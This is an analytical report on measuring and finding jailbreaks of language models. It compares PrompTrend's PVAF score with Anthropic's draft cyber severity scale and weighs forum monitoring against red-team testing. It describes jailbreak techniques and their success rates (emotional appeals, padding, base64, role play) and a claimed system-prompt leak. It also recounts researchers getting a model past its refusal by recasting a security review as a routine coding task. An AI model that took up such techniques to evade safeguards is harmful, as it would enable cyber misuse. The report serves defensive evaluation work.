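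A shared scale would also help people who disagree about the same attack. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has contacts at others. An AI Frontiers article he co-wrote reports that developers listen to testers' findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Governments also have no agreed terms for severity. Anthropic published its draft scale just after the export controls on Fable 5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) is about those controls.

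PrompTrend's scoring system counts an attack's popularity as part of its severity, while Anthropic's scale starts from what the attack lets someone do that they could not do before.

### PVAF

The PrompTrend Vulnerability Assessment Framework (PVAF) gives each attack a score from 0 to 100. Gasmi and colleagues designed it as a weighted sum of six parts but tested a version with only three:

| Part | What it measures | Weight in the design | Weight in the test |
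|---|---|---|---|
| Harm potential | How badly someone could misuse the output, directly or as a step in a larger attack | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Exploit sophistication | How complex and innovative the technique is | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Community adoption | Engagement, reposts and mentions on other platforms | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Cross-platform efficacy | How well the attack works on different families of models | 0.15 | Not used |
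| Temporal resilience | Whether it keeps working after patches and updates | 0.15 | Not used |
| Propagation velocity | How fast it spreads between communities | 0.15 | Not used |

The test uses the three parts of the score that analysts can estimate from a post and the reactions to it. In the full design, these three parts give a preliminary score, and the system calculates the six-part score after trying the attack on models.

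The design then adds or subtracts points as circumstances change. An attack gains 5 to 15 points when variants appear, 15 when someone builds it into an attack tool, 10 when peer-reviewed research cites it and 10 when regulators take an interest. These additions can total 50 points, while harm potential contributes at most 20. An effective fix by the developer removes 5 to 20 points, and retests could also lower the scores for resilience and efficacy.

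It is odd for an attack's sophistication to raise its severity score. A complicated attack may be harder to detect, but a simple one is easier for other people to use. In the researchers' own tests, emotional appeals succeeded more often than encoded text. In the tested version of the scoring, a crude attack that nobody had shared yet would score 33, in the "low risk" band, even with the maximum score for harm.

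### How well PVAF predicts success

When several security researchers scored attacks independently, their rankings had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so people can apply PVAF fairly consistently. To check whether the scores were meaningful, Gasmi and colleagues compared them with the results of trying the attacks on nine models from 2024 and 2025.

Attacks with low scores (0 to 33) succeeded in 11.27% of tests, and attacks with moderate scores (34 to 66) in 16.90%. The moderate group made up 44.6% of the tests. A team that tested only this group would do slightly better than one that chose the same number of tests at random, finding about 55% of the successes instead of about 45%.

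The correlation between score and success was 0.318, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 10% of the variation in success (0.318 squared). The researchers also report an area under the curve of 0.72. This means that a randomly chosen successful attack would have a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The most prominent result in the abstract, an accuracy of 78%, is hard to interpret. It measures how well attacks were sorted into low and moderate risk, with 82.0% of the low-risk attacks and 75.8% of the moderate-risk ones sorted correctly. But the PVAF score defines those two groups, and the paper gives no independent standard for the correct answer. The figure can't be the accuracy of using the two bands to predict whether attacks succeed. Treating every low score as a prediction of failure and every moderate score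 as a prediction of success would give an accuracy of about 57% at the published rates, while always predicting failure would give 86%.

The success rates are also surprisingly high. Across both bands, the rate in the validation was about 13.8%, but only 2.0% of all attempts in the study succeeded. The validation used 22,152 tests, exactly one ninth of the study's 199,368, and there were nine models. The researchers may therefore have combined the nine results for each version of an attack and counted it as successful if any model failed. If each model failed 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would fail in 1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6% of cases. Shared weaknesses would make the figure somewhat lower, which is consistent with 13.8%. This is an inference, because Gasmi and colleagues do not explain the difference. If it is correct, the validation shows how well PVAF predicts that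 an attack will work on at least one of nine models, which is less useful to a company that runs only one.

The 22,152 tests are not independent, because they probably include the near-duplicate attacks, each in 71 versions. The published margins of error, less than one percentage point, are calculated as if every test were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between versions of the same attack, the tests would carry as much information as about 2,800 independent ones, and the difference between the bands would still be clear. With a correlation of 0.5, they would carry only as much as about 600, and the difference would be borderline.

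A more serious problem is that the researchers changed the bands after seeing the results. They started with bands of 0 to 19, 20 to 39, and 40 and above, but moved the boundaries to 33 and 66 because attacks that scored 42 to 47 succeeded less often than attacks that scored 34 to 41. Both groups are now in the moderate band, which hides the reversal. The moderate band has a higher average success rate than the low band, but the researchers evaluated the new boundaries on the same attacks that had led them to make the change. A fair test would need new attacks. The reversal also affects the highest scores in the data, where a team working down the list would start.

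No attack scored above 47, so the validation did not test the upper half of the scale, including the score of 80 at which developers were to receive a warning. Severe attacks may be rare in public forums, as Gasmi and colleagues infer from the lack of high scores, but the formula also makes high scores difficult to reach. To score 80 in the tested version, an attack would have to average about 81 across harm, sophistication and adoption, and a new attack has had no time to become widely adopted.

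The researchers conclude that including social adoption and temporal resilience makes PVAF better than purely technical measures. But they did not include resilience in the score they tested, and they report no comparison with a score that left out adoption. Their validation also measures whether attacks succeed, not how much harm they do. PrompTrend tests attacks directly, so predicting their success is mainly useful for deciding which to test first.

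### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with industry partners. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step were fivefold, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

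The scale applies only to cybersecurity. Anthropic published it with a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers are supposed to block. The classifiers should block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and for now also "high-risk dual use", such as developing exploits, which security professionals do legitimately. They allow many requests for "low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems, and should allow benign work such as debugging. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, which Anthropic itself publishes) does not count as a cyber jailbreak.

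A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
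- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

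Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could score high on one and low on the other, for example if it helped experienced hackers but took great skill at prompting to use.

The rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic allows raters to raise this level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak had already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody could fix it soon, or if it became much more dangerous in combination with another known problem. The rule limits a developer's ability to play down a jailbreak after scoring it, but developers and outside researchers can still disagree about the scores.

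Capability gain is the most likely subject of such disputes, because a score of 0 ends the process and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. One way to understand this rule is to think of harm as what each attack adds, multiplied by how many things it works on and how many people can use it. If the attack adds nothing, the product is zero. On a scale where each step multiplies the severity, adding scores is roughly equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, but adding a score of 0 does not cancel the other scores, so the scale needs a separate rule for zero. PVAF has no such rule, and a high score for popularity can compensate for a low score for harm.

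Anthropic illustrates the scale with examples but does not report whether different raters would give the same jailbreak the same level. PVAF, at least, has been shown to produce consistent ratings across raters.

### The same attacks on both scales

Suppose a role-play prompt gets a model to explain how to use a free network scanner, in no more detail than the scanner's own manual. The prompt works on most models and takes no skill to use. Within a week, thousands of people have shared it.

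Now suppose that somebody posts another simple prompt, which gets a model to write working exploits that only experts could otherwise produce. The post is an hour old and nobody has reacted to it. The scores for the parts in this table are invented, but the totals follow from PVAF's formulas:

| | Scanner prompt, before it spreads | Scanner prompt, after it spreads | New exploit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
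| Harm potential | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Exploit sophistication | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Community adoption | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Cross-platform efficacy | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Temporal resilience | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Propagation velocity | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **PVAF, six parts** | 28.5 | 57 | 43 |
| **PVAF, tested version** | 13.2 | 42.9 | 36.3 |
| **CJS** | 0 | 0 | Above 0 |

Popularity alone doubles the scanner prompt's six-part score and more than triples its score in the tested version. If people also produced many variants and built the prompt into an attack tool, the modifiers would add 30 points and bring the six-part score to 87. At that score, the monitoring team would have to warn developers about the prompt, even though it repeats a manual.

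Under CJS, the scanner prompt stays at 0. It would score high on discoverability and ease of weaponization, but the rater does not reach those criteria. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task, so the score of 0 holds only if the prompt saves the attacker no significant work.

Both versions of PVAF rank the exploit prompt below the viral scanner prompt. This is a poor result for an early-warning system, because the most valuable find would be a dangerous attack that few people have noticed. CJS gives the exploit prompt the top score for capability gain and full marks for discoverability as soon as it is public, even if no one has shared it.

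Defenders can still learn something from a prompt's popularity that CJS leaves out. Thousands of people now know the scanner prompt, and if it also works on a more capable model, it might produce something much more dangerous than a manual. It would make sense to test widely shared prompts on every new model, even those rated CJS-0 on the current one. A provider might also want to fix a popular but minor jailbreak because it generates many forbidden replies. But anyone can inflate a prompt's popularity with fake accounts, so a team that ranked its finds by upvotes could waste days on a harmless prompt that an attacker had promoted as a distraction.

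### How severity changes as other tools improve

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment, so a jailbreak's level can change even if the jailbreak and the model stay the same. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that let a model find it at that time, when no other tool could, would have provided a large capability gain. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell is CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

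A monitoring team would have to rescore old attacks when other tools improve, as well as when the attacked model changes. PVAF's planned retests would show whether an attack still worked, but not whether its output still mattered.

Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 find a certain type of flaw becomes less severe if a rival company releases a model that readily does the same, even though Fable 5 is no safer. Raters would also have to decide whether a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool. Some leading models were cheap to jailbreak in the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If an attacker can get the same help from one of them, a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds little. Scoring it that way would be realistic, but the least careful developers would then lower the severity of jailbreaks of everyone else's models.

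### Comparison with software flaws

Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using a standard called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage this does to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ease of exploitation includes whether the attacker needs an account or a user's help. CJS uses the same level names as CVSS, from none to critical.

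The CVSS base score describes the flaw itself and does not fall when the flaw becomes well known. Log4Shell still scores the maximum of 10, years after developers released a patch, because an unpatched computer is as vulnerable as ever. CVSS measures changing threats and each organisation's circumstances separately. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today scores 0 on CJS because CJS rates what the jailbreak adds, not the damage the flaw can do.

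Jailbreaks are harder to score than software flaws, which are either present in a given version of a program or not. A jailbreak may work only once in 50 attempts, and it may stop working after an unannounced update. A CJS level is therefore informative only when reported with the model, its safeguards and the date.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in the history of CVSS and two other systems that software defenders use. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, so a team that patches strictly in order of CVSS score spends much of its time on flaws nobody exploits. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a single score with a series of questions that lead to a decision, such as waiting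 or acting immediately.

This history is a good argument against combining severity and popularity in one number, as PVAF does. A score of 43 could mean a harmless prompt that many people are sharing or a dangerous one that few have noticed, and these need different responses. A monitor could instead report a severity level like CJS alongside figures on how fast the attack is spreading. It could still use PVAF's measures of adoption and speed, but someone would first have to test whether they predict misuse. CJS doesn't completely separate severity from popularity either, since discoverability partly measures how likely attackers are to use a jailbreak.

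Neither CJS nor the tested version of PVAF counts how many models an attack affects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale inspired by CVSS, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, which treats a technique that works on ten models as more dangerous than one that works on only one. A developer scoring jailbreaks of its own product can ignore whether they work on other models, but a public monitor or a government office would need to know which other companies to warn.

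The industry has since moved towards a common scale. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

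## Coverage and what each method can and cannot see

A severity scale ranks only attacks that somebody has already found. Whether monitoring could replace scheduled tests depends on what each method covers. The main evidence about what public monitoring finds comes from Gasmi and colleagues' 2025 experiment with PrompTrend.

### The PrompTrend experiment

The researchers tried 198 posted attack prompts, each in 71 altered versions, on nine models: GPT-4, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, and Claude Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Sonnet and 4 Opus from Anthropic. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results do not cover current ones.

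Only 2.0% of the attempts produced harmful output. The models refused 52.9% of the time and gave ambiguous replies 44.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.2% were technical errors. The success rate was lowest on GPT-4.5, at 0.6%, and highest on Claude 4 Sonnet, at 4.1%. It also varied with the source of the prompt:

| Source | Prompts | Success on all models | On Claude models | On OpenAI models |
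|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| All sources | 198 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.3% |

The researchers do not explain why none of the prompts came from X.

About half of the Discord prompts relied on psychological pressure, while two thirds of the GitHub prompts were technical. Gasmi and colleagues therefore advise companies that use Claude to watch Discord, and warn users of OpenAI's models about code-based attacks from GitHub. The second warning is based on a gap of 0.2 percentage points between GitHub and Discord.

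The first is better supported, but less certain than it looks. The published margin of error for Discord prompts on Claude models, 3.7% to 4.1%, treats all 30,175 tests (85 prompts, 71 versions and five models) as independent, but each prompt accounts for 355 of them. If the results for the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the tests would provide as much information as about 830 independent ones. The range would then widen to 2.6% to 5.2% and overlap with the range for Reddit prompts.

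Emotional manipulation was the most successful change, working 4.9% of the time, followed by padding the prompt with harmless text (4.4%), presenting the request as a theoretical discussion (3.7%), role play (3.5%) and claiming expertise (3.4%). Base64, a way of encoding text as letters, digits and a few symbols, succeeded 2.7% of the time, and a simple letter-substitution cipher 1.2%. Padding involves no psychology and did almost as well as emotional manipulation, so Gasmi and colleagues overstate their finding when they call psychological manipulation the dominant threat to the models of the time.

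They also conclude that attacks rarely transfer between companies' models, because only 12 of the 71 changes (16.9%) succeeded more than 2% of the time on both model families. Later in the paper, they describe the same figure as 16.9% of "successful prompts" and then of "attacks", which are different things. The 2% threshold also makes transfer look rarer, because the average success rate on OpenAI's models was only 1.3%, so a change had to do much better than average there to count.

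Newer Claude models were more vulnerable, with success rates rising from 0.9% on Haiku to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI's models improved over a similar period, from 1.9% to 0.6%. The researchers reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service and Anthropic's directly, so any filtering by Azure would have lowered OpenAI's rates. The trend in Claude models did not last. The number of working jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 11 on Fable 5, although Fable 5's suspension cut its test short.

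### Errors in the published figures

The largest uncertainty concerns the ambiguous replies, which include partial compliance. If one in 20 of them contained usable harmful content, the overall success rate would rise from 2.0% to 4.2%. Claude 4 Sonnet, the worst model, would be about three and a half times as vulnerable as GPT-4.5, the best, instead of seven times, because ambiguous replies made up 59% of the total for Claude 4 Sonnet and 29% for GPT-4.5.

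The total of 199,368 tests matches the 312 prompts that the researchers had before removing near-duplicates, which suggests that they tested the duplicates too. The reported error rate is further evidence of this. The researchers attribute the excess to retries, which would mean 72,954 retries, with at most three per test. If every request had the same chance of failing, that many retries would require a failure rate of about 38%. Around 2% of tests would then fail four times in a row and count as errors, ten times the reported 0.2%. This is not proof, because pausing between retries may have made them more likely to succeed.

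The figures for OpenAI's models are also inconsistent. Prompts from every source succeeded at least 1.5% of the time on these models, but the overall rate is 1.3%, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. One possible explanation is that the rates by source cover the 198 distinct prompts while the overall rate covers all 312.

The paper also gives the same statistic, 892.4, for three significance tests: one on how often the two companies' models refused, one on how often attacks on them succeeded, and one on the differences between the 71 changes. At least one of these is a mistake, because a table gives 147.6 for the second test. These problems make the finer comparisons unreliable, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that most attempts failed.

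### What the experiment leaves out

One of the paper's research questions is how intelligence from communities can improve on fixed benchmarks. The researchers did not run a benchmark or a red team on the same nine models, so they can't answer it from this experiment. For a fair comparison, a team of testers would need the same models and a similar budget, and the researchers would then count how many attacks each method found and how many both found.

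It is also unclear how many of the 198 prompts were community discoveries. PrompTrend's GitHub collector searches security research repositories and existing vulnerability collections. Some of the 36 GitHub prompts may therefore have come from researchers, and a defender could have found those by reading the literature.

The success of emotional appeals is weak evidence of what communities invent, because the researchers added the appeals themselves. They could have applied the same 71 changes to prompts written by professional testers or taken from a benchmark. The mix of prompts on each platform is better evidence of what people post, and it suggests that Discord users favour psychological pressure.

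The most useful measure of coverage would be the number of prompts that worked at least once, preferably in the form people posted them, but Gasmi and colleagues do not report it. A 2% success rate could correspond to very different numbers. If each of a prompt's 71 versions had an independent 2% chance of succeeding against a model, about three quarters of the prompts would succeed in at least one version, but if the successes were concentrated in a few prompts, most of the collection would be useless against that model.

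The test protocol also sends each version as a single prompt, so it leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation. The researchers cite work by Amazon in which attacks over several messages had a 71% higher success rate.

The experiment shows that people were posting some attacks that worked on commercial models in early 2025, at least after rewording. It can't show whether the developers already knew about them, or how many other attacks PrompTrend missed.

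### Attacks that public monitoring misses

PrompTrend's dataset covers only English-language public forums. Gasmi and colleagues report that the same Amazon research found attacks in other languages could increase a model's vulnerability by up to 195%. They translated their prompts into Arabic, French, Russian and Chinese, which tests whether English attacks still work in translation but doesn't uncover attacks that speakers of those languages devise themselves.

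A Korean example shows how much an English-language system could overlook. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, studied 609 conversations with Luda, a chatbot that played a female college student and became popular in South Korea in early 2021. Users had posted the conversations on DC Inside, a site similar to Reddit. In 309 of them, the user was testing the chatbot in some way:

| Purpose | Conversations |
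|---|---|
| Technical tests | 109 |
| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 |
| "Taming" the chatbot or using it as a dating simulation | 59 |
| Hate speech or sexual harassment | 51 |
| Extracting personal information | 20 |
| No test | 300 |

PrompTrend would have missed these posts because it did not monitor DC Inside and its filter matched English terms. The conversations were also posted as screenshots, so even a Korean keyword filter could have searched only the titles. Choi and colleagues extracted the text with text-recognition software, then paid a worker to correct typing errors, remove stray text and restore the emojis that the software had dropped.

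Even once the text was readable, GPT-4 often misidentified what the users were doing. It chose the correct purpose from the six 38.1% of the time, while always answering "no test" would have been right 49.3% of the time. GPT-4 often labelled ordinary conversation as a test, and it mistook attempts to draw the chatbot into hate speech or social controversies for technical tests. The people who labelled the data did not always agree either, and a current model would probably do better. But anyone who uses a language model to monitor posts needs evidence that it can interpret the slang and politics of each community covered.

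Luda's developer had an advantage over a general monitoring service because the conversations came from a forum section devoted to Luda. Most applications have no such forum, and attackers have little reason to publicise a weakness in one bank's customer-service bot. Even if someone posted the attack, a service that tested it on the underlying model could wrongly conclude that it didn't work, because the weakness may lie in the bank's own instructions, documents or tools.

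Some communities are also trying to avoid outsiders. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) warns that valuable information is moving from open forums to private or harder-to-reach places as users become more aware of large-scale data collection. The paper cites earlier work for this trend and did not measure it, and it covers cybercrime in general rather than jailbreaks. Still, the invitation-only Discord servers in the 2023 study by Shen and colleagues were an early case of people hiding jailbreaks from defenders.

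To get more information from the forums that remain open, the researchers built DarkBot, a group of language-model agents that poses as an ordinary user and asks questions. They matched 20 pairs of similar threads and had DarkBot join one thread in each pair. Over seven days, the threads it joined gained an average of 3.85 more pieces of threat information than the others. In 104 live conversations, people revealed details of current data breaches and of new attack techniques that others were already trying.

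A monitor that only reads posts therefore misses what people would have said if asked. How much it misses is uncertain, because the comparison threads had no extra participant and some of the gain may have come from keeping the conversation going. A piece of threat information can also be as minor as a web address, which is far less than a working jailbreak.

### Attacks that people keep back

People who discover a powerful jailbreak often have good reason not to post it. AI Frontiers notes that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical and similar weapons. Both require confidentiality, and Anthropic's requirement covers even problems it has already resolved. An unscrupulous person who wants money can sell the technique instead.

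A monitoring team can miss an attack even if the finder tries to warn the developer. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a co-author of the AI Frontiers article, emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply, and SpaceXAI apparently did not follow up. Reading public forums would not have uncovered the email.

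Public monitoring probably misses the most dangerous attacks most often, because both responsible researchers and criminals have stronger reasons to keep those private. The attacks collected by PrompTrend had low PVAF scores, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it.

AI Frontiers reports that many jailbreakers reject confidentiality agreements and publish their findings on X. X is therefore one of the more promising places to look for strong attacks, so the lack of any prompts from X in PrompTrend's final set is a serious gap.

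The most visible jailbreak may also not be the one that matters. 0DIN attributes the US government's action against Claude Fable 5 to the disputed jailbreak that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced and SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic attributes it to the Amazon researchers' findings instead. A monitor would have had good reason to concentrate on Pliny's post and could easily have missed the findings that took the model offline.

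### Attacks that testers miss

The Amazon findings may also illustrate a gap in pre-release tests. Willison (2026) quotes an account by Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. The researchers gave several models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they made a routine coding request. The researchers then worked by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

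Moussouris considers it absurd to call this a jailbreak, because fixing security flaws is one of a coding model's most important jobs. Testers who are asked to produce ransomware or break into a system may not think to try an ordinary maintenance task, and it isn't clear whether any of Fable 5's testers tried one. A forum monitor might also have missed it, since the request didn't look like an attack.

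Testers' coverage depends on who they are and what they try. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. In July 2026 they found universal cyber jailbreaks of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, within hours, according to the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Yet the model's safeguards held in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests that month. The two teams may have had different access, tasks or budgets, but a developer who had seen only FAR.AI's result would have been too confident in the safeguards.

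FAR.AI's research also shows how testers can build on public discoveries. According to AI Frontiers, FAR.AI combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A monitor could have collected all these techniques without finding a post that combined them successfully. Monitors could supply the techniques and testers could combine them, finding attacks that either method alone would have missed.

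Automated testers can try many more combinations than people can, but they tend to repeat the few kinds of attack that work. Gasmi and colleagues call this mode collapse. Rainbow Teaming, an automated method, counters it by rewarding attacks for differing from one another as well as for succeeding. Its designers still have to decide which differences count, so the method may miss attacks that vary in ways they never considered.

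Choi and colleagues identify a gap that is harder to close with more computing power. They argue that red-teaming has mostly focused on models that carry out tasks, and that artificial test conversations do not capture how people treat companion chatbots. Users of the companion chatbot Luda mixed affection with suspicion, and some tried to train it to respond as they liked. A tester with a few hours and a list of forbidden requests is unlikely to behave this way.

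Davies reported in 2025 that the AISI team had broken every system, but we can infer little about coverage even from that record. One successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable without showing how many other attacks would work.

### Estimating how many attacks nobody has found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, could also give a rough estimate of the number of attacks on a model. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish.

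Suppose that testers find 40 attacks and public monitoring finds 30, and that 10 attacks are on both lists. Monitoring has found 10 of the testers' 40 attacks, or a quarter. If it has also found a quarter of all attacks, its 30 finds imply a total of 120:

estimated total = (testers' finds × monitoring finds) / shared finds = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

Together the two methods have found 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different attacks, which leaves about 60 of the estimated 120 undiscovered. On this estimate, testing covers a third of all attacks and monitoring covers a quarter.

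The estimate is imprecise because there are so few shared finds. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 115, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70 to 160. The number of unseen attacks could therefore be from about 10 to 100.

The result also depends on when two prompts count as the same attack. A strict rule might recognise only 5 of the shared attacks, while a loose one might match 20:

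| Shared attacks | Different attacks found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65 | 240 | 175 |
| 10 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

Analysts would need to agree on a definition of an attack before comparing the lists. A similarity threshold like PrompTrend's would not settle this, because two prompts can use the same technique in very different words. Analysts would also have to use the same version of the model and its safeguards for both lists, since an update can change which attacks work.

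The two searches must also be independent. If testers get ideas from Reddit, they will find many of the same attacks as the monitors, and the estimate will be too low. A developer would have to leave out any attack testers had copied from a public source, such as the 30 public jailbreaks one of Anthropic's partners tried on Fable 5. Easy attacks cause the same error even without copying, because both groups are likely to find them and miss the difficult ones.

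Attacks that nobody posts are a more serious problem. The formula assumes that monitoring is as likely to find the attacks on the testers' list as any other attack, but monitoring cannot find unposted attacks. Suppose that besides the 120 attacks in the example, criminals keep another 120 to themselves, and the testers find none of them. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 attacks with 10 in common, so the estimate would still be 120, half the true number, and it would not change if the criminals had 1,000 secret attacks.

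The estimate could also be too high if the testers were especially good at finding attacks that people don't post, because few of their finds would then appear on the monitors' list. It would be right on average only if testers found posted and unposted attacks equally often. Nobody knows whether they do, but it is unlikely because people have reasons to hide the most dangerous jailbreaks.

A provider could improve the estimate by adding a third list, of attacks found in its traffic. If attacks on the testers' list turned up in the traffic much more often when they were also on the monitors' list, the provider would know that some attacks are easier to find than others and could adjust the estimate. The total would still leave out attacks that none of the methods can detect.

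Counting all attacks equally would also hide the ones that matter most, so a provider would want a separate estimate for universal jailbreaks. There may be too few of them for the method to work. If testers found two and monitors found a different one, the lists would have no attacks in common and the formula would divide by zero. For Fable 5 at launch, the testers' list would have been empty because they had not found a universal jailbreak.

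## Timeliness from discovery to fix

An attack can keep doing harm until a fix takes effect, even after defenders find it. Gasmi and colleagues expect monitoring to help, because a system that reads forums every hour should detect a new jailbreak well before the next scheduled test. How much time this saves depends on the delays before anyone posts the attack and after the monitor finds it.

### The parts of the exposure window

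The exposure window has four stages. Private use lasts from the first time the attack works until someone posts it, and detection lasts from then until defenders notice the post. During confirmation, defenders reproduce the attack and decide whether it is serious enough to fix. During repair, they build, test and release the fix. Reading forums more often shortens only the detection stage.

Suppose a company tests its model every 90 days against all attacks posted since the last test. An attack posted at a random time waits an average of 45 days for the next test, while a monitor that checks every hour finds it in half an hour on average. If the attacker used the technique privately for 30 days before it was posted, confirmation is immediate, and repair takes 14 days, the average time from first use to fix is 30 + 45 + 14 = 89 days with quarterly tests and about 44 days with hourly checks.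 Faster detection would barely shorten this further, because private use and repair account for 44 days.

| Defenders check | Average wait after posting | Average exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 45 days | 89 days |
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 59 days |
| Every week | 3.5 days | 47.5 days |
| Every day | 12 hours | 44.5 days |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 44 days |

Weekly checks achieve 92% of the saving from hourly checks. Hourly checks, which PrompTrend uses, are worthwhile mainly for attacks that people post as soon as they find them and that a provider can block within hours.

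Counting days understates the benefit of monitoring if many more people use an attack once it is public. If attackers succeed 10 times a day while the attack is private and 1,000 times a day after it is posted, quarterly testing allows 59,300 successes and hourly polling about 14,300. Monitoring prevents 76% of the successes in this example but shortens the window by only 51%. This calculation counts all successes equally, though the private users may be more dangerous.

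The example understates the value of testing in one respect, because testers can find an attack before anyone posts it. If a quarterly test were certain to find the attack, the average wait from first use would be 45 days, and the window would be 45 + 14 = 59 days however long the attacker kept the technique private. Quarterly testing would then give a shorter window than hourly monitoring whenever private use lasted more than 45 days. Some of the 2023 jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, so monitoring only Reddit would have been slower than such a test. But testers often miss attacks. If each test had a 50% chance of finding this one, the average wait would rise to 135 days.

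On a hosted model, traffic monitoring can also find an attack during private use, because the attacker has to send prompts to the provider. *JailbreaksOverTime* predicts that its active monitoring method will miss some jailbreaks at first but catch them soon afterwards if they work and become widely used. An attacker who uses a technique rarely and tells nobody could escape detection for longer. The paper's data can't show how quickly a detector would catch a new attack, because the simulation introduces each prompt from the JailbreakChat website on the day its net votes peaked and omits everything before that.

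### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after weeks of red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Around 10 June, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have used several AI agents to get past its safeguards and obtain useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt.

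Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and does not turn off the separate safety classifiers. It also said that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

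An outside monitor could have replayed the prompts, but only Anthropic could search all its traffic for successful uses of them. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the monitor would also have had to check which model answered to avoid mistaking an answer from Opus for a jailbreak of Fable.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison was running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute and recorded the first failure at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived.

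The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

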